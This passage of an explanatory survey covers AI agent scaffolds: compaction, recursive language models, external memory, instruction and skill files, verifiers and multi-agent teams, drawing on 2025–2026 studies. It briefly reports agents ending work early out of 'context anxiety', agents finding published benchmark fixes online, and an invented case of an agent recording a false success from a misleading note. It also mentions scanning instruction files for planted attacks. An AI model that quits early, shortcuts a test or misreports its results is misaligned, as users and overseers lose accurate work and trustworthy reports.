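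This is good evidence that a scaffold can make a large difference to an unchanged model when space is short. We can't tell how much of the difference came from shortening and how much from the reminders, because Lewis changed them together. Each task also had only one run per version, and Lewis set the rule's values during earlier work on the same families of benchmarks. All four were fairly small models that people can run themselves, with windows far shorter than those of leading models, so a leading model would have the same problem only on a much longer task.

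### Compaction

Clearing tool results leaves the model's own messages in place, and on a long enough run those fill the window too. Compaction replaces older messages with a summary. When the record approaches a set limit, the scaffold has a model summarise the older part, then continues the run with the summary and the recent messages intact. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), a guide to building a small scaffold, recommends labelling the summary to show the model that details are missing.

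Compaction requires deciding what to leave out before knowing what the agent will need. OpenAI gives the example of losing the reason a fix failed, in which case the agent may well try it again. Such losses may be why compaction lowered scores on ProgramBench. On a very long run, the scaffold has to compact repeatedly, so the model eventually works from a summary of earlier summaries.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic had the scaffold clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handoff of the current state and next steps. The new agent has no access to anything the handoff leaves out.

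Context-Folding, a 2025 proposal that Albayaydh and colleagues describe, is meant to compress the context at more natural points. The agent works on a subtask in a separate branch, and when it finishes, the scaffold folds the branch into a short summary. A finished subtask should be easier to summarise than an arbitrary stretch of unfinished work, because its outcome is already settled.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex now has an option that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next instead of relying on a single summary. The model can also search earlier windows for a test result or requirement missing from its notes.

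### Recursive language models

These methods all put text into the window and then try to remove some of it. Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, keep most of the text out from the start. The scaffold treats the long text as data, and the model writes code to examine it. For example, the text might be an email archive of ten million tokens, and the question might be how many different people complained about a late delivery.

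1. The scaffold loads the archive into a variable in a Python session. The model's input contains the question and a short description of the variable, but none of the emails.
2. The model writes code to print the first few emails and sees how the archive marks the sender and the date.
3. It writes code to pick out emails that contain words such as "late" or "delivery".
4. Word matching can't tell a complaint from a thank-you note, so the code splits these emails into batches and calls a language model on each batch. This is the recursive step. Each call returns a list of the people who complained.
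5. The code merges the lists, removes duplicates and counts the names. The model reads the total and answers.

Each call has to read only a small part of the archive, and ordinary code combines the results, which is the task models do worst when reading a long text. But the model has to choose the right way to combine them. If each call in step 4 returned a number instead of a list of names, adding up the numbers would count twice anyone who appeared in two batches.

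Braintrust (2026), a company that makes software for testing AI systems, investigated whether models could learn this kind of mistake from training. A model might learn to add up batches on a task where that is correct, then do the same where it is wrong. The predicted failure did not appear, but one result moved by about 0.4 when only the random seed changed, so Braintrust did not rule the effect out. There is better evidence for helpful transfer. Ben Burtenshaw found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could do better on longer inputs after training on short ones with this method.

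The method should work best when a question splits into parts whose answers code can combine, as in counting complaints or following the cups. It may help less with predicting a chess player's next move from hundreds of past games. The model could search for similar positions, but a player's style is spread across all the games, and there is no obvious rule for combining what each one shows.

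## External memory

External memory lets an agent save text of its own for a later step, conversation or task, in addition to searching existing text such as the archive in the email example.

### The memory cycle

Suppose a user mentions to her travel-booking agent in March that she can't take early flights because she walks her daughter to school. For the agent to act on this in June, the remark has to pass through four stages.

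1. Writing. The model can call a tool that saves a note, or the scaffold can use a separate model call to pick out facts after each conversation. The simplest scaffold saves the whole conversation and leaves the choice for later.
2. Organising and pruning. In September the daughter may start taking the bus. Mem0, a popular open-source memory system, was designed in 2025 to look up stored facts that resemble a new one and have a model decide whether to add, update or delete. Zep, another system, keeps a graph of people and things, with the dates on which each fact about them held.
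3. Finding. Keyword search needs shared words, so "book me a flight to Lisbon" would find the remark but "get me to Lisbon by noon" would not. Similarity search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for related meanings, and could find the remark either way.
4. Loading. The scaffold adds the note to the model's input.

*Memorix* (2026) describes several ways that coding agents load stored text into the model's input. They load an instruction file at the top of a project in full before the first step, but load one in a subfolder only when they open files there. For a skill, they load just the name and description, and the model has to request the rest. They load ordinary files only when the model reads them. Text loaded at the start uses tokens on every call, but text left out helps only if the model retrieves it. Hermes, a coding agent covered in *Harness Engineering*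 (2026), attaches subfolder instructions to tool results, which leaves the cached beginning of the input unchanged. It also scans instruction files for planted attacks and blocks any file it flags.

Developers use external memory for different jobs. On a long task, notes like Codex's let an agent continue after its context window fills up. These notes have to be exact, but the agent can discard them when the task is done. An assistant that remembers a user needs to keep facts for months, and some of them will stop being true. Carrying lessons from one task to the next is probably hardest, because a lesson has to fit a situation different from the one that produced it.

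### Four designs from 2023

Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, gave an agent several attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model wrote a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold included it in the next attempt's input. The method needs a signal that the attempt failed, such as a test result.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 characters, each with a dated list of observations. To choose which ones a character should recall, the scaffold scaled three numbers to between 0 and 1 and added them:

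score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score decayed exponentially with time. Relevance was the similarity between the observation and the current situation. The model rated importance from 1 to 10 when it stored the observation, so it had to predict what would matter later. Periodically, the model drew general conclusions from recent observations and stored those too.

Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft and stored what it learned as programs. When a program worked, such as one for crafting a tool, the scaffold saved it with a description, and later programs could call it. The saved programs were similar to modern skill files.

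Charles Packer and colleagues based MemGPT on the way an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The model itself called functions to move text out of the context window and bring it back.

### Memory systems against plain search

Most tests of memory systems ask questions about a long chat history. The obvious baselines are to put the whole history in the context window or to retrieve the chunks that best match the question. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) compared eleven memory systems with these baselines on three benchmarks, using three fairly small or cheap models. The memory systems beat plain retrieval with two rounds of search in nine of 99 comparisons.

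On LongMemEval, the benchmark that most favours direct lookup, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 90% of the questions correctly with plain retrieval. It got 84% right with either the full history or the best memory systems. On the harder MINT-Eval, it scored 39.7% with the full history, 38.4% with the best memory system and 34.5% with retrieval.

He and colleagues then traced individual facts to see where the memory systems lost them. One system, Memory-R2, preserved only 73% of the sampled facts in full. Others kept nearly everything but made it harder to find, by splitting evidence across several notes or rewording it. An easy remedy was to search the original history as well. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the LongMemEval score of one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8%, slightly above plain retrieval.

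A separate paper with almost the same title, *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026), suggests that memory systems mainly help weak models. Peng used 152 questions about one 419-turn conversation to test memory systems and Pi, a coding agent that received the conversation as a plain file and searched it with its ordinary tools.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Total cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
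| Full history | 74% | 92% | 95% | $17.84 |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% | about $37 |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% | about $7.40 |
| Pi with a plain file | 63% | 91% | 99% | $6.95 |

Plain files are a poor choice for a model that doesn't use its tools well. With GPT-4o-mini, the coding agent Claude Code almost never opened the file and scored 29%. With Opus 5.5, Pi did at least as well as every other method and cost less. Its lead in accuracy doesn't show that search works better, because the file included photo captions that the other methods didn't get. On the 88 questions that didn't depend on photos, Pi scored 100%, while Mem0 and the full history scored 99%. The conversation was short enough to fit in every model's context window, and Peng ran each combination only once.

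A more capable model can't recover information that a weaker model left out of memory. Opus 5.5 could answer only 45% of the questions when GPT-4o-mini had built Zep's memory graph, compared with 87% when Opus 5.5 had built the graph itself.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, also got good results without a memory system. They let GPT-4o-mini run up to four rounds of keyword search over raw chat logs. This method averaged 58.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best structured memory, 41.1% for the full history and 28.0% for MemGPT. They built the search system themselves and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. Their system scored only 8.8% on questions that required combining several facts after some had changed.

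Plain search does well here because nothing has to be discarded before the question is known. A memory system, like compaction, must select what to keep without knowing what will be needed. It can still save money when many questions share one history. Peng estimates that with Opus 5.5, Mem0's lower cost per question would make up for the cost of building the memory after about 600 questions.

### Lessons from earlier tasks

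*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether memory makes an agent better at a job, rather than only better at answering questions about a chat. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first solved earlier tasks from a code repository in chronological order while a memory system recorded notes. The researchers then froze the notes and gave the agent a later task from SWE-bench Verified. They had to block search engines and code-sharing sites because, with open web access and no memory, the agent solved 93% of the tasks, often by finding the published fix. Without that access, it solved 73%.

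On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, it solved 35.3% without memory and between 35.3% and 42.6% with memory, depending on the history and which of five memory systems it used. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, memory made almost no difference on average. Notes from earlier work helped a little, mostly with what to change inside a file. They rarely helped the agent find the right file, which it could already do fairly well.

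Giving the agent the complete records of the earlier tasks worked about as well as the notes, with a success rate of up to 39.6% on the difficult tasks. Across both groups of tasks, it also cut the number of steps by about a third, probably because the records included dead ends and test results that the notes left out. But on the difficult tasks, the agent read 2.5 to 5 times as many input tokens.

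### How a wrong note spreads

Memory also made the agent fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Chen and colleagues examined 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They read the runs that failed with memory and found 115 in which a remembered solution had visibly misled the agent. Most often, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component or stage, even after finding the correct file. Sometimes it kept following the old fix when evidence from the current task contradicted it.

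The Django bug shows how this could happen, though the rest of this example is invented. After fixing the username check, the agent saves a note that is right for usernames: "In this project, end patterns with `\Z`, not `$`." Weeks later, the agent works on code that scans a text file line by line, where `$` is correct because it matches at the end of every line. Its search for notes about patterns returns the old one, so it changes `$` to `\Z`, and the scanner now matches only at the end of the file. If no test covers this, the agent records a success and saves another note saying that it applied the project's convention to the scanner, so the next search finds two notes that agree.

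An ordinary mistake affects one run, but a stored one can recur whenever a task looks similar, and each use can produce more notes that support it. Chen and colleagues froze the notes before the final task, so their 115 failures show only how a note leads to a bad edit, not how far an error would spread over months. Voyager's rule of saving only what has worked would not have stopped the first note, because that fix did work. Saving the rule with its reason, its conditions, and a link to the original run would help more.

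### Instruction files

People can also write notes for an agent. An AGENTS.md file gives coding agents standing instructions for a repository, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, and many coding agents will write one on request.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They used four models on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had supplied a file. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038). More capable models did not write consistently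 better files.

The agents did follow the instructions. They ran `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, and the model-written files raised costs by 20–23%. The evidence on cost is mixed, though, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study that found efficiency gains for Codex agents. Repository overviews, which many context files include, did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

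An instruction file is therefore most useful for rules an agent can't work out from the code. The tests may understate this benefit, because a patch can pass every test and still break a team's conventions.

### Skill files

A skill covers a type of task rather than a repository, and often includes scripts as well as instructions. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested human-written skills on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and scaffold. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, where models probably already knew more.

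Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that these skills fit the test tasks too closely. One task asks the agent to find days of flooding at US Geological Survey stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days, with code. Liu and colleagues made the conditions gradually more realistic for Claude Opus 4.6:

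| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, for the agent to load if it chooses | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant skills | 43.5% |
| Five that the agent found among 34,000, with the task's own in the pool | 40.1% |
| Five that the agent found among 34,000, without the task's own in the pool | 38.4% |

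Most of the benefit disappeared once the agent had to find general-purpose skills for itself. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in the last condition than with no skills.

In three of the *SkillsBench* setups, agents wrote their own skills for each task and then tried to solve it with them. Pass rates fell by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with no skills, while human-written skills raised them by 18 to 25 points in the same setups. The agents sometimes never found the skills they had written, spent effort on writing that they could have spent on the task, or confidently followed wrong advice.

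These agents had no chance to practise before writing. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Luna that chance. An agent tried tasks with a draft skill, and a second agent running the same model read the records, worked out what had gone wrong and revised the draft. A separate reviewer, which could not see the second agent's reasoning, then accepted or rejected the revision. On 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, the pass rate was 60.7% with the resulting skills and 56.4% with the human-written ones. People might also have written better skills with the same rounds of testing. Still, this is good evidence that models can write useful guidance when they can check it against results.

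### EvoHarnessBench

Scaffolds change too, as developers add tools, skills and subagents. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps its old abilities when this happens. They took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and released the tools, skills or subagents in three to six stages, starting with the most widely used and never removing any. At each stage, an agent with no memory of earlier stages attempted both old and new tasks.

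In the worst case, Codex running GPT-5 lost 34.7% of its performance on earlier tasks as more subagents became available. The largest loss was 5.3% with new tools and 4.0% with new skills. These losses are relative, not in percentage points. The 34.7% loss came from a set of 63 very hard tasks, of which the agent passed only about 4–5% overall, so a few tasks could account for it. An overview figure in the same paper shows larger losses, including 46.4% for subagents.

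On the other benchmark, which consists of office work in business software, Ke and colleagues looked at why agents failed tasks they had previously solved. The lead agent had mostly stopped calling subagents it had used successfully before. Calls to irrelevant new subagents were a smaller problem.

GPT-5 passed 30.2% of the business tasks with every tool available and 26.0% with only the tools each task required, though it used nearly three times as many tokens with the full set. Adding MemToolAgent, a memory system that learns from past tool use, raised the 30.2% pass rate to 38.6%. On the very hard tasks, however, the score was 10.1% with MemToolAgent, compared with 12.2% without memory.

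### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a major reason AI does not do more people's jobs. People become useful over months, he wrote, by picking up context, examining their failures and making small improvements. A model starts each session without what it learned in the last one. Patel had spent about a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, and found them decent at each task but unable to improve with feedback.

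He compared written instructions to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

The usual reply is that a model can learn without changes to its weights. Notes can hold what a new employee would learn about a workplace, and a context window of a million tokens can hold a lot of past work. Research on many-shot learning showed that models can also learn from examples in the prompt.

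The results on skills support part of this reply. Written advice raised pass rates by an average of 17 points without any change to the models, so text can clearly convey some expertise. *Skill∞* worked even though, as in the saxophone lesson, each new attempt started from notes on earlier failures. But those tasks had automatic tests. Without them, an agent that picks podcast clips could easily save the wrong lesson.

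Without that kind of checking, the results look more like Patel's experience. Instruction files that models wrote for themselves didn't help, and self-written skills made performance worse. Notes from a repository's history raised scores on difficult tasks by at most 7 points. Long contexts are not an obvious substitute either. Putting the complete records of up to 35 earlier tasks in context saved steps, but success rates were no higher than with the better memory systems. Yen and colleagues also found that models can get worse at inferring patterns as they see more observations.

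Patel seems to be right that current agents learn poorly from experience, but the evidence doesn't show that frozen weights are the cause. Agents have plenty of places to store a lesson, but they are much less reliable at working out what the lesson is and when it applies. Training the model on a wrong lesson would not correct it. None of these tests followed an agent for months or compared it with a new employee, so they don't measure how large the gap between the two is.

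A model's weights don't change in a chat either, so the lack of learning can't on its own explain why a model does worse as an agent than in a chat. But a chat user can remember what went wrong last week and mention it in the next request.

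## Repeated attempts, checking and teams of agents

A scaffold can also raise an agent's score by using more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. It can have the model try a task several times, check the attempts and pick one, or divide the task among several agents. The extra compute costs money, so a fair test compares an elaborate method with the simplest method given the same budget.

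### Independent attempts

If a model solves a task 30% of the time, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is therefore 83%. For a success rate p and k independent attempts, researchers call this chance pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The gains from repeated attempts can continue up to very large numbers of attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. It solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of AlphaCode's ten best answers was right.

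The formula applies only when p is the success rate on a single task. A model that averages 30% on a benchmark might have a 30% chance on every task, or it might always solve three tasks in ten and never solve the rest. In the second case, more attempts would not raise its score. Most benchmarks probably fall somewhere in between, so using the average score as p overstates the benefit of repeated attempts.

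A high pass@k is also useful only if the scaffold can identify a correct answer using a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model.

### How a verifier limits the gains

Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right, and the verifier accepts 27 of them. The other 70 are wrong, and it accepts 14 of those. So only 27 of the 41 accepted answers, or 66%, are right.

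More attempts can't improve that figure, because each accepted answer is equally likely to be right. If the scaffold allows five attempts and submits the first answer that the verifier accepts, it submits an answer 93% of the time and a correct one 61% of the time, well below the pass@k of 83%. With unlimited attempts, it submits a correct answer 66% of the time. A stronger model that solves the same task 70% of the time would do better in one attempt with no verifier.

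If a fraction p of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). This share is lower for a weak model because most of the answers it sends to the verifier are wrong. At p = 0.1, only a third of the answers the same verifier accepts are right.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same problem with real models and real tests. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems whose original tests miss many bugs. Stroebl and colleagues used those tests as the verifier, then ran the accepted programs through much larger test suites. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

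Extra attempts can even do harm. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for an accepted but wrong one, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. In the example above, the verifier accepts 27 right answers for every 14 wrong ones, so the model is not worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about twice the benefit of a right one.

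These were 2024 models, and people had written the tests. An agent often has to write its own tests, which may be worse. Rejecting a right answer usually matters less than accepting a wrong one, because the scaffold can try again. But more attempts won't help if the verifier rejects every right answer to a task. This seems to happen, as it did with many of the tests that Agentless generated.

A proof checker is the best case for repeated attempts because it never accepts an invalid proof. The only downside of making more attempts at a formal proof is the computation they use. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove.

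### Choosing between attempts

Many tasks have no clear pass-or-fail test. For these, a scaffold can use best-of-n sampling, in which it generates n answers, has a model score them, and submits the one with the highest score. This always produces an answer, whereas a verifier can reject every answer. But each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to score well, and the research that Stroebl and colleagues review suggests that the method stops improving as the number of samples grows.

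A scaffold can also use voting, which means collecting several answers and submitting the most common one. This doesn't need a scorer, but it helps only if the model's most common answer is right. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right 30% of the time, voting lowers that to 16%. Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to differ and the right one can win with less than half the votes. It works poorly for essays or long programs, since two good ones are rarely identical.

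In self-critique, the model reviews its own attempt and revises it. The review can include new evidence, such as an error message from running its code. But if the model only rereads what it wrote, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also keep it from noticing the mistake.

Tree search lets attempts share their early steps. From a given point, the model proposes several ways to continue, the scaffold scores them, and the agent follows the most promising one. If that goes badly, the agent returns to an earlier point and tries another. This requires steps that can be undone, which is possible when an agent can restore an old copy of a code repository but not when it has sent an email.

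Triframe, a scaffold made by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gets around this by choosing between actions before running any of them. At each step, as METR describes it:

1. An advisor subagent suggests a strategy.
2. Several actor subagents propose actions in parallel.
3. Several rater subagents compare all the proposals, also in parallel.
4. The scaffold runs the action with the highest rating.

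This is in effect best-of-n sampling at every step. The scaffold never runs the rejected actions, so it has nothing to undo. But the raters have to judge each action without seeing its result, and each step takes many model calls, where ReAct takes one.

Whether this is worthwhile seems to depend on the model. In preliminary measurements by METR, GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. METR also found no significant advantage for commercial scaffolds over its own.

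In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a looser version of the idea, with one planner, one actor and one rater. This setup beat ReAct on GAIA's middle level for three Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. However, the ReAct agents had no text editor and used a web browser instead of a search tool, and Starace didn't equalise the budgets. The gain for the Claude models may therefore have had little to do with planning or rating.

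### Simple retries and elaborate agents

By 2024, researchers had published many agents that reflected, debugged or searched a tree of possible programs, and had reported record scores for them on HumanEval. Kapoor and colleagues checked whether these methods did better than just trying again. Their "retry" method called the model up to five times, stopping when a program passed the few example tests that come with each HumanEval problem. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, so that later attempts would differ more. Kapoor and colleagues then used a larger set of tests to judge whether each final program was correct.

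The table shows the results with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. LDB is a debugging agent, and LATS uses tree search.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Retry | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Reflexion | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| LDB | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| LATS | 83.5% | $360.02 |

LDB's small lead over warming was within the variation between runs. LATS, the tree search agent, cost over 90 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Results were similar with a newer version of GPT-4. Warming solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45, and Reflexion solved 87.8% for $3.90. Reflexion and LATS also had the model write extra tests, and bad tests may partly explain why both agents did worse than a single attempt.

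HumanEval problems are short, and GPT-4 could already solve most of them, so a clever method could add little. Kapoor and colleagues thought that planning and debugging might help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. But they objected that nobody had compared the elaborate agents with simple repeated attempts, so the published scores were not evidence that reflection or search had caused the gains.

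Later comparisons at equal budgets mostly favour simple methods too. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) summarises several. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that voting often beat both reflection and debates between models when given the same number of tokens. In 2026, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that most of the automatically designed agent teams they tested did worse than a vote among five answers, at up to ten times the cost.

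However, the size of the token budget can change which method performs best, so a short test can favor the wrong one. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) proposes a method for long automated research tasks and compares it with others at matched token budgets. It reports that on four tasks from FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the new method was behind the best alternative on every task after a quarter of the budget, but ahead on every task at the end.

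### What a team can add

Several agents can work at the same time, and each starts with an empty context window. This makes a team attractive for research, which may involve far more reading than one agent can fit in its window or finish quickly.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a well-known example. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan in external memory. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, and gives each a part of the question. The subagents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether it needs another round of searching. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

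In Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the right answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. Running searches in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

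But the team used much more compute. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team used about fifteen times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". A scaffold that does this is still useful, especially if a single agent would run out of context or give up early, but this doesn't mean that a team makes better use of each token.

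Fresh context windows could help even at equal cost, since models get worse at using their input as it gets longer. Subagents can also have roles suited to the task, and task-specific subagents raised scores on ProgramBench.

### What a team can lose

Agents have to tell each other what they found, and their messages leave things out. Suppose a lead agent sends a subagent to investigate Django's username bug. The subagent reports that the pattern in the ASCII validator is wrong but doesn't mention that a second validator in the same file has the same bug. The lead agent fixes the first one and has no reason to look for another. A single agent would have had the whole file in its context, including the second validator.

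Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in its context, and M = g(C) the messages that a team would pass on instead. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, says that processing data can't add information about Y:

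I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much information one variable contains about another. Anyone who has C could write the same messages M and answer from those alone, so the lowest achievable error rate with C is never higher than with M.

The proof assumes a reader that makes perfect use of C, which no current model does. Tran and Kiela point out that a team may catch up when the context is so long or cluttered that a single agent can't use it well. The proof also assumes that C is fixed, but in Anthropic's example, the subagents fetched pages that the single agent never got to, so the team had information that C did not contain.

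How much a team loses depends on how much its members can tell each other. In *TeamGym* (2026), agents that each held part of the information had to reach a joint decision. Their success rate rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the limit on each message went from 32 tokens to 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain, so short messages can be enough for some problems.

A lead agent can divide work badly among its subagents. Anthropic's early lead agents started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. They also gave vague instructions, such as to "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated current supply chains. Anthropic got better results by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested sources and clear limits.

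Other teams of agents had similar trouble. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the records of seven popular systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three broad groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. Changing the systems' design improved success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. So bad scaffolds caused some of the failures, but fixing them left the teams far from reliable. The systems used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and newer models may coordinate better.

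Adding more agents also increases total token use. In tests on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total rose with each agent added. These figures don't show how many agents build the best application.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

The broadest comparison of teams with single agents is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools were the same for every design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

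- Independent agents work separately, and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out work and reviews what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others exchange messages.

The table gives average scores, with the change from the single agent in relative terms for the worst and best of the four teams.

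| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Best team | Change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
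| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but they did much better on finance and much worse on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues read the records to see why. In finance, one agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them.

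PlanCraft tasks are mostly short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up budget they needed for the task.

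Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks, and to hurt above that. The finance and PlanCraft results fit the rule, but the table has exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%, and the best team gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%. Yang and Shi add that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter correction. Whether the work splits into independent parts looks like a better guide to when extra agents help.

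Independent teams did worst on at least four of the six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues say this was because nothing caught one agent's mistakes before they reached the final output. They estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are for the extra work that coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

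Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, but by their own figures the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Yang and Shi note that the single agent took an average of 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. Extra reading, as well as the division of labour, may therefore have contributed to the finance result. Unequal budgets are a less likely explanation for the teams' losses on PlanCraft, since more compute should have helped them.

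### One agent against a team in 2026

Two tests from 2026 controlled the budget more tightly. Tran and Kiela used questions that require combining several facts and gave each system the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use the whole budget in one attempt, while five kinds of team had to divide it among their agents, for example by solving the question in stages, debating it, or answering separately and having a judge choose.

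With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, while the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but neither had room for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. Two of the models were versions of Gemini 2.5, whose interface did not control thinking tokens precisely. A more important limitation is that answering these questions involved none of the long searches that a team can carry out in parallel.

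Yang and Shi tested agents in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A model played the customer. The agent had to follow company policy while either making the right changes to a database or helping the customer fix a phone. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on policy, all running the same model. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

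They capped the team's output at four times a fairly high estimate of the single agent's usual output. The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed their basic checks, and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. The worst case was on telecom, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3% of the tasks alone and 10.7% as a team. The agents used up their budget in 68% of those team conversations.

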